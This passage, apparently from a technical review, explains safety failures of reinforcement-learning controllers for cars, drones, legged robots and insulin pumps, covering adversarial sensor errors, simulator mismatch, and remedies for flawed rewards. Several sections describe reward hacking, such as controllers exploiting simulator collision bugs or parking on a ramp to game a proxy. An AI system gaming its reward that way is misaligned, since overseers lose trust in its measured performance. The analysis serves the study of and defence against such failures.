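violations: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5

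reward: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 130 = 103

The mixture stays within the budget and earns more than 100 points, so the controller assumed to be the best is not. The same argument applies to any controller that leaves part of its budget unused. The argument requires a controller that can remember its random choice for the whole run, although Liu and colleagues note that in most environments an ordinary controller can also reach the limit exactly.

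A controller at the limit has no room for error. Any sensor fault that raises its average cost, however slightly, breaks the constraint. Liu and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage from a single wrong observation. Let V(s) be the expected discounted safety cost from state s onwards, and V′(s) the same cost if the observation at s is wrong but all later ones are correct. Then

V′(s) − V(s) ≤ 2Lε × (p_s × C + γC/(1 − γ))

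Here ε is the largest possible error in the observation, and L measures how sharply the controller's behaviour changes with the observation. If L is 1, an error of 0.05 can shift at most 5% of the probability from some actions to others. A smooth controller has a small L and reacts less to a false reading. C is the highest safety cost for a single step. p_s is the probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step if the controller takes the most dangerous action available, so it is high near danger and low far from it. The last term, γC/(1 − γ), covers everything after that step and assumes the worst case, in which every later step could be unsafe.

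Liu and colleagues take p_s as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. That is sensible, but p_s has little effect on the bound. With the discount factor in their experiments, 0.995, and a cost of 1 per violation, the last term equals 199, while p_s adds at most 1. For L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound allows about 20 extra violations from one bad reading, four times the budget of five they used in training. Smoothness matters much more than p_s, because L multiplies every term. The 19 m controller, an extreme case, switches from no braking to full braking at a single reading, so no finite L describes it there and the bound does not limit its violations.

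### Violations under random and chosen errors

To measure the damage in practice, Liu and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for covering ground and incurs a violation at every step on which it breaks a speed limit or leaves a corridor. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe area. The training method adjusted the weight on safety until the controller committed no more than five violations per run, but it did not prepare the controller for bad readings.

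The team then corrupted the observations, either with random errors or by searching for the most damaging errors of the same maximum size. They tried four search methods. The table gives average violations per run, with the most damaging method in the last column.

| Task | Steps per run | Largest error | No error | Random error | Chosen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184 |
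| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.025 | 0 | 20.5 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 0.025 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 0.025 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42 |
| Ant-Circle | 300 | 0.025 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 81 |

In Car-Run, chosen errors put the car in violation on 92% of its steps. Random errors did between three and 54 times less harm, depending on the task, but they still pushed the controller over its budget in four of the six tasks.

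The direction of an error can matter more than its size. One of the four methods picks the errors that change the controller's actions the most. In Car-Run it produced 0.04 violations per run, fewer than with perfect readings, because the errors made the car travel less far and stay away from the limits. The errors that caused 184 violations also raised the car's reward from 561 to 625, so a team that watched only the reward would have concluded that the car was doing well.

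These results only partly fit the budget argument. In theory the best controller uses its whole budget, but most of these controllers used little of theirs when the readings were correct. A robot can still be very close to a limit without violating it, and the Car-Run figures suggest that the car was. The reward there mainly measures distance covered, and it rose by about 11% as the car went from almost never violating a limit to violating one nearly all the time. The car had therefore probably been running within about 10% of its speed limit.

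Slower controllers had fewer violations. Liu and colleagues trained Car-Run controllers with two other methods, which earned 6% and 9% less reward. Chosen errors of the same size caused at most 23 and 27 violations in these controllers, compared with 184 in the faster one. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. Their slower Car-Run controllers, which earned between 7% and 15% less reward, had no violations under chosen errors of up to 0.1. Errors of 0.2 caused between 29 and 68 violations, compared with 257 for the faster controller. These results match what the margin explanation predicts, but they don't prove that the margin protected the slower controllers, because the controllers differ in more than speed. Robust training also reduces violations, but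 it usually lowers the reward too.

### Which errors do real sensors make?

Liu and colleagues present the errors they chose as a model of realistic faults, such as sensor noise or mistakes in a vision system. But real sensor errors are not chosen to cause a crash, and random errors did much less damage in their own results. Whether the worst case is a fair test depends partly on how many readings the controller uses.

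If a controller's action depends equally on n inputs, each with an error of up to ε, errors that all push the action in the same direction can add up to as much as nε. Independent random errors, spread evenly between −ε and ε, mostly cancel out, and their typical total is ε√(n/3). The worst case is therefore √(3n) times the typical one, which is about 1.7 times for one input and 20 times for 130 inputs. Neural networks are not this simple, but the calculation shows why random noise can be a poor guide to the worst case when a controller has many inputs.

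Fan and colleagues compared random sensor errors with errors chosen to cause unsafe behaviour, using a small wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. Its controller receives 130 numbers: 128 that summarise the camera image, plus the robot's speed and turning rate. They trained it to break the speed limit on no more than 5% of steps, and with correct observations it did so on 4.2%, close to the maximum allowed. Random errors of up to 0.1 in each number never sent the robot off the track in five runs, but chosen errors of the same maximum size did so in 17 runs out of 19. When the errors were twice as large and chosen using the controller's own network, the robot left the track in all nine runs, compared with none of nine under random errors. Some of those random errors had the same total energy as the chosen ones, so the different outcomes came from the direction of the errors.

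There were few runs, but the gap is too wide to be chance. It is still unclear whether a real fault could produce such errors, because the team altered the numbers after the camera image had been encoded and did not tamper with the camera itself. A scratched lens or a change in the light would have to shift many of the 128 image values in a specific harmful combination. Deliberately chosen errors also did less damage in a driving simulator, where they made a car that otherwise almost never broke its speed limit do so on about 12 steps per run, out of as many as 1,001.

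Random noise can also have severe effects. In one of Fan and colleagues' simulations, a drone that had no violations with correct observations had 129 in 300 steps when those observations had random errors of up to 0.1.

Real sensors fall somewhere between the two, because their errors aren't aimed at the controller but aren't independent either. In Vettoretti and colleagues' model of the Dexcom G6, even the part of the error called noise is correlated over time. With the median values they estimated, the correlation between the noise in two readings is about 0.92 when they are five minutes apart and about 0.27 when they are half an hour apart. A reading that is too high will probably be followed by several more, so an insulin controller that checks the last few readings is mostly checking the same error repeatedly.

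When a decision depends mainly on one reading, an ordinary bias can be the worst case. For the 19 m controller, a sensor that always reads 1 m too long does as much harm as any error of up to 1 m can. Insulin control relies heavily on a single glucose sensor, so a worst-case test is quite realistic for an insulin pump with a faulty sensor. The same test is probably too harsh for a robot with a camera and 130 inputs, though a test with independent noise is probably too mild.

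Researchers still often use mild sensor noise. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated drones with Gaussian position noise of about 1 mm and no bias, drift or dropout. According to *MEMBOT* (2025), few robot learning studies focus on sensor dropout, and most robustness tests use artificial noise without prolonged outages.

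Experiments on real machines include persistent errors but seldom isolate them. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), a drone controller trained to copy an expert avoided obstacles in simulation but completed three real flights without a collision. A version trained with deliberate disturbances completed nine out of 12. The team blames part of the gap between simulation and reality on sensor noise, along with differences in the drone's dynamics, imperfect motors and obstacles of a different shape. The flights cannot show how much each contributed.

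## How differences between simulator and deployment cause failures

Suppose the reward is right and every sensor reading is exact. The 19 m controller can still hit the obstacle, because it learned when to brake from a simulated car that always slows by 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 22.5 m to stop. It has 19 m, so it hits the obstacle at

√(15² − 2 × 5 × 19) = √35 ≈ 5.9 m/s

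On a dry road, a 0.1 s delay between the brake command and the brakes responding has the same effect as a distance reading that freezes for 0.1 s. In both cases, the car starts to slow 17.5 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 3.9 m/s.

With the wet road and the delay together, the impact speed is 7.1 m/s. Much smaller differences also cause a collision, such as brakes 1.5% weaker than in the simulator or a 20 ms delay.

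### Five kinds of difference

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen ways in which simulators differ from real robots. Most of those that affect how the system responds to an action fit into five groups, and each group can cause the 19 m controller to fail.

| Kind of difference | Change in the braking example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Road allows 5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² | Hits the obstacle at 5.9 m/s |
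| Missing physics | Braking force takes 0.2 s to build up | Hits it at 3.9 m/s |
| Action delay | Brakes respond 0.1 s late | Hits it at 3.9 m/s |
| Situation never simulated | The obstacle is a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1 m/s | Hits the pedestrian at a closing speed of 5.3 m/s |
| Change after deployment | Brakes lose 0.5% of their original force each month | Stops in time for two and a half months, then hits it every time |

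A simulator has a wrong parameter when it models an effect but gives it the wrong value. Friction is a common example because it has no single correct value. On a race track, it varies with small changes in temperature and dust, according to *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025). Tyre behaviour also depends on load and inflation pressure, and *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls accurate modelling of all these effects infeasible.

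Tuning a simulator's parameters cannot make up for physical effects that the simulator leaves out. Most robot simulators assume perfectly rigid parts, but real joints have backlash, a small free movement between the gears. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that controllers trained without backlash were brittle on a real humanoid. Simulators also rarely model the battery. Its voltage drops under heavy load, which reduces the motors' torque during the fast movements that need it most.

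Simulators often treat motors as if they responded instantly and without limit. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) found that controllers for a flying robot that lands on wheels transferred to the hardware only if training included the motors' response and a 20 ms delay in the observations. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that safety measures can add to the mismatch. Engineers often set up virtual walls around a real robot but leave them out of the simulator, so the controller is never trained with walls that override its commands.

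Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. If the controller's input doesn't distinguish an ambulance from other traffic, no amount of training in that simulator would teach it to pull over for one. They call a simulated state a blind spot if the controller's action there is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that give it the same input. A state can therefore be a blind spot even if the controller has acted acceptably there many times, and a single unacceptable action is enough to prove it.

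The last group consists of changes after installation, such as wear, heat, new weather or a road closure that alters the traffic at a signal. Testing before launch cannot detect these changes, because the simulator may have been accurate at the time.

### How training exploits a simulator's errors

A learning algorithm cannot distinguish a high score that comes from real physics from one that comes from a shortcut in the simulator's code. Suppose the simulator moves a car in steps of 0.1 s and checks only at the end of each step whether the front bumper is inside an obstacle. At 15 m/s the bumper moves 1.5 m per step, so it can be just short of a barrier 1 m thick at one check and past it at the next, and the simulator records no collision. A controller rewarded for speed could learn to time its approach so that this happens on every run. On a real road, it would drive into the barrier at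 full speed.

This is closely related to reward hacking, since the simulated score is a proxy for the real one. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists simulator errors that controllers can exploit, including solid objects that overlap, false impulses from rounding errors, and surfaces that stick when they should slide. It recommends replaying successful runs with a smaller time step or slightly different contact settings and discarding any behaviour that stops working. In the barrier example, a time step of 0.01 s would move the bumper only 15 cm per step and expose the exploit.

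Unrealistic simulation of contact between objects seems to be a frequent cause of failure. *ConCent* (2026) reports that controllers trained in simulation often exploit unrealistic contact and then fail on real robots. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a wooden block to a target. Without force or touch sensing, some controllers learned to shove the block so hard that it slid the rest of the way, and others learned to roll it. Both methods worked in the simulator, but a slight change in the physical parameters could make them fail. The success rate was far lower on the real arm than in simulation. Exploitation of the simulator probably explains only part of the drop, because the camera's estimate of the block's position was sometimes wrong by more than 2 cm.

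Some simulators are themselves neural networks, trained on recordings to predict the next state. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined several such simulators of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Their training data held 10,000 recorded rows, none of which was a fall. The simulators were accurate on recordings kept back for testing, but controllers trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes outside the simulators, compared with at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside them. Training had moved the controllers into states and commands far from anything in the recordings, where the simulators still predicted steady walking.

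Simulators are usually tested by their average error over recorded data. But Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, and a controller can learn to visit that transition repeatedly. They propose judging a simulator by the largest difference between simulated and real results that any controller could produce, so that an error counts for more if a controller could exploit it.

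### How small errors add up

Small simulator errors that training does not exploit can still accumulate over a long run. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on their total effect. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002).

Take one controller and run it in the simulator and in the real system, with a safety cost between 0 and 1 at each step. For any state and action, the simulator and reality each give a probability to every possible next state. The total variation distance between these two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If the simulator gives a 2% chance of a skid and the real chance is 3%, with no other outcomes except not skidding, the distance is 0.01. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and actions. The lemma then takes four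 steps:

1. Start both systems in the same state. Their next-state distributions overlap in at least 1 − ε of their probability, so it is possible to pair the random outcomes in such a way that both systems move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. Each later step adds at most ε to the probability that the two have separated. After t steps, this probability is at most tε.
3. While the systems are together, their expected costs are equal. Once they separate, the costs differ by at most 1 per step. The expected costs at step t therefore differ by at most tε.
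4. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

ε(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 9.9. The highest possible total cost is 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so an error of one part in a thousand at each step can shift the result by almost a tenth of the whole scale. Because of the factor (1 − γ)², the limit grows quickly as the horizon lengthens. With γ = 0.999 and the same ε, it is 999 on a scale of 1,000, so it barely constrains the result.

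Lobel and Parr showed that the standard formula overstates the damage. Step 2 adds ε every time, as if systems that had already separated could separate again. The exact probability of separation is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which changes the limit to

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

This gives 9.0 instead of 9.9. The difference is larger for less accurate simulators: at ε = 0.02 the older formula gives 198 on a scale of 100, while the exact one gives 66. The lemma compares one controller in two systems. If engineers instead choose the best controller for the simulator, its cost in the real system can exceed that of the best controller for the real system by up to twice the limit, or about 18 points when ε is 0.001.

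No formula based on ε and γ alone can improve on the exact limit, because some systems reach it. One example is a robot that never falls in the simulator but has a 0.1% chance of falling at each real step. If it can't get up and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends on the ground, its expected total cost is 9.0. A system reaches the limit only if the simulator is wrong in the harmful direction at every step and the harm is permanent.

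Most systems tolerate these differences better. If the same robot gets up within five steps, each fall adds at most 5 points and the total is about 0.5. Feedback also helps. A car that brakes gently can measure its distance ten times a second and brake harder if it is slowing less than expected, so a slightly wet road has little effect. The 19 m controller cannot do this because it already brakes as hard as it can. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a controller can transfer well from an inexact simulator if it tolerates the remaining differences.

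The lemma can also be uninformative. After 0.1 s of braking, the car is travelling at 14.4 m/s in the simulator and 14.5 m/s on the wet road. If both systems are deterministic, their next states always differ, so ε is 1 and the lemma allows almost any cost, even for a controller that would handle the mismatch easily. For systems with continuous quantities such as speed, Dann and colleagues often prefer the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are.

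### When the controller's own errors lead it off course

A controller can also drift into unfamiliar states through its own mistakes, an effect that is clearest when it learns by copying an expert. *Physical AI* describes a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell for a controller that makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in states the expert visits. A mistake can take it to a state the expert never reached, where it has no example to copy, and in the worst case every later step also goes wrong. Over T steps the expected extra loss can be of order T²ε, so doubling the length of a run may quadruple the harm. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with little extra loss, and the controller also trains on the states its own mistakes lead to, the expected extra loss grows only in proportion to T.

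Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the controller learns from its own mistakes in the simulator. But it encounters only the states that the simulator's physics and the training rules allow. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) explains that training for walking robots ends a run when recovery is no longer possible. The controller therefore rarely experiences states where it can't recover, and its actions in them are noisy and inconsistent.

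Training in harder conditions can help a controller even when its real task is easy. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a four-legged Unitree Go1 trained in simulation at forward speeds of up to 0.5 m/s, while earlier work had used speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. The narrower training made the controller less stable on the real robot, even though the robot was never commanded to go faster than 0.5 m/s. Fast walking probably exposes the controller to bigger stumbles, which a real robot can also have at low speed.

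*Tune to Learn* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a reaching task. The team started a controller from matching positions in simulation and on a real robot, then compared its outputs. The robot's path differed more when the outputs differed more, and the team concluded that unfamiliar states caused most of the gap. The correlation fits that explanation but does not show whether the outputs or the path diverged first.

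### Failures on real machines

In *SONIC-K1*, Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026) trained a small humanoid robot, the Booster K1, to copy recorded human movements. Training included no delay between command and movement, and it allowed the legs about two to three times the torque permitted on the real robot. At the knee, for example, the limit was 112 newton metres in training and 40 on the robot. The controller avoided falls on 98.7% of test movements in one simulator and 98.4% in another, but on the real robot, which wore a safety belt, the legs shook during steps and turns.

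The team then looked for the cause by changing one condition at a time in simulation, using 200 movements for each test. The robot avoided falling in at least 98% of runs when they cut motor strength to 70%, added a 2 kg load, tripled the sensor noise or applied the real torque limits. But increasing the delay from 20 ms to 40 ms lowered the success rate from 98.5% to 56.0%. Increasing the damping in the joints worked as a remedy in simulation but made the real robot perform worse.

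The successful fix was further training with the real torque limits, random delays of up to 40 ms and two smaller changes. It raised the success rate from 76.7% to 96.6% in a separate test of 1,985 simulated movements, with a 40 ms delay and the real torque limits. The real robot then walked and turned without the earlier shaking. Kolesnichenko and colleagues made all four changes together, so it is unclear from the repair how much of the shaking the delay caused. Their simulations suggest that delay was the main cause, but the same simulator had been wrong about the damping.

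Drones are similarly sensitive when a task leaves little room for error. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), a drone has to tilt to fly through a narrow gap. When the team removed either random pushes or random variation in the drone's response to commands from training, success fell significantly for gaps tilted at 60° or 80°. A race car in *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* overshot its goal because the simulator modelled skidding badly, and it stopped more precisely after 20 real practice runs.

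Dao and Fern deliberately created a mismatch by tying a spring to one rear leg of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They had trained the controller with domain randomisation, varying body mass, joint settings and floor friction, but none of these variations resembles a spring. In four-second trials the robot ended up to 2.2 m from where it should have been, and it could not walk sideways in one direction at all. They also trained an unmodified Go2 to walk on its hind legs. The simulated robot hardly drifted, but the real one moved 1.2 m forwards when told to walk 2 m sideways. Such drift is only a loss of performance in an empty laboratory, but it could be a safety failure beside a staircase or a person.

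The most serious failure involved Digit, a humanoid robot. Its controller could walk backwards in simulation, but the real robot consistently fell over backwards. Dao and Fern tried to correct the simulator with data from the real robot, which had worked for the Go2. Because Digit always fell, the data contained no valid example of backward walking, and the adjusted simulator did not reproduce the fall. Controllers retrained in it failed the same way as the original.

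## First view: correct the objective

Even with perfect sensors and a simulator that matched the road exactly, the 19 m controller would still drive at full speed until the last moment and stop 25 cm from the obstacle, because its reward favours that. The car at the blocked junction would still crash on 2% of trips, however accurate its readings were.

The main argument for starting with the objective is that the other three remedies depend on it. Robust training needs a score to optimise for the worst case, better state estimates only help a controller pursue the reward it already has, and a safety filter enforces a condition that somebody has to write. If that score, reward or condition omits something important, these remedies won't correct the omission. Improvements elsewhere can even add to the harm. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, larger networks did worse on the true objective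 under five of the nine flawed rewards.

But nobody can write a complete objective for driving. Some researchers therefore change what designers have to write, while others use training methods that allow for mistakes in the objective.

### Turning safety into a constraint

A constrained Markov decision process asks designers for a tolerable crash rate instead of a price per crash. The usual training method, the Lagrangian method, then finds the price automatically. It combines the reward and the safety cost in one score:

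expected reward − λ × (expected cost − B)

B is the cost budget, and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current controller many times and average its reward and its cost.
2. Adjust the controller to raise reward minus λ times cost, with λ held fixed.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (average cost − B), or with 0 if the result is negative. The step size η sets how fast the price moves.

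At the junction, driving straight on saves 5 points and causes a crash once in 50 trips. The designer removes the old crash penalty, counts each crash as a cost of 1 and allows one crash per 1,000 trips. With λ = 100 and η = 1,000 at the start, driving on is worth 5 − 100/50 = 3 points, so the controller drives on. Its average cost of 0.02 per trip is 0.019 above the limit, so λ rises by 1,000 × 0.019 = 19. After eight such rounds λ is 252, just above the break-even penalty of 250, which nobody had to calculate. Driving on is now worth slightly less than zero, so the controller stops to look.

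A controller that always stops never crashes, so λ then falls by 1 each round until it drops below 250 and the controller drives on again. After that, the controller drives on in one round out of every 20, and its crash rate over all the rounds averages exactly one in 1,000. But a team that saved the controller from a round in which it drives on would install one that crashes on 2% of trips. Changing λ in smaller steps reduces these swings. A controller that chooses at random could also meet the budget by driving on in 5% of trips. This would use the whole budget, as Liu, Guo and colleagues proved the best controller does in a tempting problem.

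Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained training shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. If the cost counts only collisions, a car that parks on a ramp to raise everyone else's average speed has a cost of zero, so no value of the multiplier λ will change its behaviour. Such a cost also treats stopping 1 cm from a pedestrian the same as stopping 5 m away.

A safety limit is often easier to specify than the size of a penalty in the reward. A doctor who knows that a dose is dangerous can set a maximum without deciding how many points to deduct for an overdose. This helps where people know the limits, but it doesn't prevent harms that nobody thought of.

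### Reading the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method of the same name for dealing with harms that the reward's designer did not foresee. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and should prefer dirt paths to grass. After installation, the robot encounters lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives into it.

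The method treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in the light of the places she had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training world. Let w be a list of candidate true weights, one for each type of terrain. Then

P(written reward | w) is proportional to exp(β × w·φ)

Here φ measures how much of each terrain the robot crosses in the training world when it follows the written reward, so w·φ is the true value of that behaviour. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each w, after correcting for how well other written rewards would have done.

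The training world has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero. Every weight for lava therefore fits the evidence equally well, and we cannot infer from Alice's silence about lava whether it is safe.

Suppose the direct route crosses five squares, two of them lava, and a detour crosses nine squares with no lava. Each square carries a time penalty of 0.1 points, and the lava weight is equally likely to be −5, 0 or +5.

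| True weight of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −10.5 | −0.9 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| +5 | +9.5 | −0.9 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward still drives through the lava if it maximises expected reward, because the direct route averages −0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. They found it safer to assume the worst weight separately at each step than once for the whole route. They worked with a limited sample of candidate weights, and a single candidate is unlikely to be pessimistic about every terrain.

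Inverse Reward Design tested its method on small grid maps whose test versions were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers describing each square, none of which stood for lava. It did about as well when the designer's reward was a direct function of those numbers, but worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The method then had to reason from the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. A robot that followed the reward literally also did worse with the classifier, because it could label lava as the target.

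The last row of the table shows that this caution would also keep the robot away from unfamiliar terrain that was valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would steer clear of a pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer will be a better use of the uncertainty. Their version also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it has to solve planning problems during inference, which is slow in complex settings.

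A deeper problem is that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes the written reward works well in training. Suppose the training world includes the blocked junction and the designers set the crash penalty at 100. The resulting car crashes on 2% of trips, and the method treats this as evidence that the designers find such driving acceptable. The method can protect against new terrain, but it may reinforce a wrong weight on something familiar.

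In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them into one estimate of the true reward. This made the designers' work easier and improved the robot's performance. If one of the environments contains lava, the method can estimate lava's weight in the reward from what the designer wrote, but somebody still has to think of including lava.

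### Staying close to a trusted controller

Laidlaw and colleagues try to use a flawed reward safely without identifying its flaws. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on a base controller's behaviour. Reward hacking becomes possible when training moves the controller away from that behaviour, so they limit how far it can move.

They measure the departure by comparing how often the two controllers reach each state and take each action there. If the base controller does so with frequency b and the new one with frequency n, the departure D (the chi-squared divergence) is the sum of (n − b)²/b over all states and actions. Raising a common behaviour from 20% to 30% of the time adds 0.05 to D, while a car that spends half its time parked on a ramp, where human drivers spend 0.01% of theirs, adds about 2,500.

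Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base controller, and let G be the new controller's gain in proxy reward. Measure all gains in standard deviations of the reward under the base controller. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. Split the proxy into r times the true reward plus an error. Under the base controller, the error has variance 1 − r².
2. The most that a controller can gain from the error, given its departure D, is √((1 − r²)D). This is an application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
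3. Whatever remains of G must come from the true reward, so

true gain ≥ (G − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

With r = 0.8, G = 1 and D = 1.44, the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.72)/0.8 = 0.35 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a departure of D = 4, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

In training, the controller maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √D. Nobody can calculate D directly in a large system, so a second neural network learns to distinguish the two controllers' behaviour, and its output provides an estimate of D. A simpler alternative penalises differences in the actions chosen in each state, but small differences in action can add up and lead to very different states, as they did in the insulin task.

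The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values, meaning those closer to zero, are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Controller | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base controller | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
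| Penalty on different states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Penalising √D prevented hacking in all three tasks. It also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base controller in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the epidemic task. A limit on departure from the base controller restricts useful new behaviour as well as harmful. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some problems a better controller exists but the bound never rises above zero. They reply that maximising the bound still prevents hacking, since the base controller scores zero. That is reassuring only if the base controller is safe. The guarantee also covers only average reward, so crashes could become more frequent if enough other trips improved.

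Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength by checking the true reward, which designers do not have in practice. In Liu, Sun and Zheng's runs, the method beat the base controller in the traffic and glucose tasks but scored lower in the epidemic task (−12.84 against −12.01). Training the second network more thoroughly raised the epidemic score to −11.06, so the failure came at least partly from poor estimates of D. The same change worsened the traffic result, though it stayed above the base controller's.

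Their alternative considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and trains the controller against the worst of them. In the same units, the true gain in that worst case is

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

For the first example above, this gives 0.40 instead of 0.35, so the new bound is slightly less pessimistic. The resulting controllers beat the base controller in all three tasks. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose r using the worst-case score, which does not require the true reward.

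However, performance depends heavily on the choice of r. In the traffic task, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. Of the eight values up to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a controller better than the base. The older method beat the base at six of the eight matching penalty strengths. Their selection rule picked 0.3, but with only two good settings among eight, the rule needs testing on more than a few simulated tasks.

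### Low test error and high regret

Instead of writing a reward, designers can also train a model to predict it from behaviour that people have scored or compared. Lukas Fluri, Skalse and colleagues (2025) showed that even if the model does well on examples kept back from training, this guarantees very little about the controller trained with it.

They measure a controller's failure by its regret, which is the gap between its true reward and the best possible reward, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible rewards. Regret therefore ranges from 0 for the best possible controller to 1 for the worst. They call a set of training data safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on those data leads to a controller with regret below a chosen limit L.

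If cars stand still on a ramp in 0.1% of a set of traffic recordings, a reward model could wrongly give those cases the highest possible reward and be right about everything else. Its average error would be at most 0.1% of the reward range, both on these recordings and in a test on similar ones. But a controller trained on this model could learn to park on the ramp for the whole run. Fluri and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch.

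They also proved that a small enough error always rules this out, provided the data cover every state and action. The required error is tiny, because it depends on the rarest case. Even in the most favourable problems, their guarantee needs

ε < p × L / √2

where p is the probability of the rarest state and action in the data. If p is one in a million and L is 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.000007% of the reward range. The formula is tight to within a factor of √2, so a cleverer proof could not relax it much.

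More varied data may not solve the problem either. Suppose there are 100 bad controllers that visit entirely different states and actions. However the designers collect their data, the states and actions visited by at least one of these controllers will make up no more than 1% of it. A reward model can be wrong about that 1% and still have an average error of 1%. Adding a penalty for departing from a reference controller does not remove the problem in general, because at any fixed penalty strength, data remain unsafe to train on if the worst behaviour is rare enough in them.

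Fluri and colleagues themselves offer the strongest reply, which is that their results concern the worst reward model that fits the data, and neural networks often do better than the worst case. The results don't establish how often ordinary training produces such a model, but the wrong-drawer failures in the robot-arm trials of Luo and colleagues suggest that related failures do happen. The theorems also assume that the data are fixed. A team could collect new human judgements on whatever the trained controller does and retrain the reward model, although on a real machine the first failure, such as the parked car or the wrong drawer, would already have happened.

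### Discounting uncertain rewards

If a reward model is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, a controller could give less weight to rewards there. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimates of each action's value and also collects reward scores from three simulated human annotators. With Singha's settings, the controller picks the action with the highest value of

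μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

where μ is the average of the five estimates, σₘ is their standard deviation and σₕ is the standard deviation of the annotators' scores. An action worth 8 with deviations of 0.8 and 0.7 scores 3.2. An action worth 5 with deviations of 0.1 each scores 4.2, so the controller prefers it.

The formula fails when values are negative, because dividing by a larger number then raises the score. An uncertain action worth −8 would score −3.2 and beat a well-understood action worth −5, which scores −4.2. The traffic, epidemic and glucose rewards above are all negative, so using the method there would require at least a change of scale.

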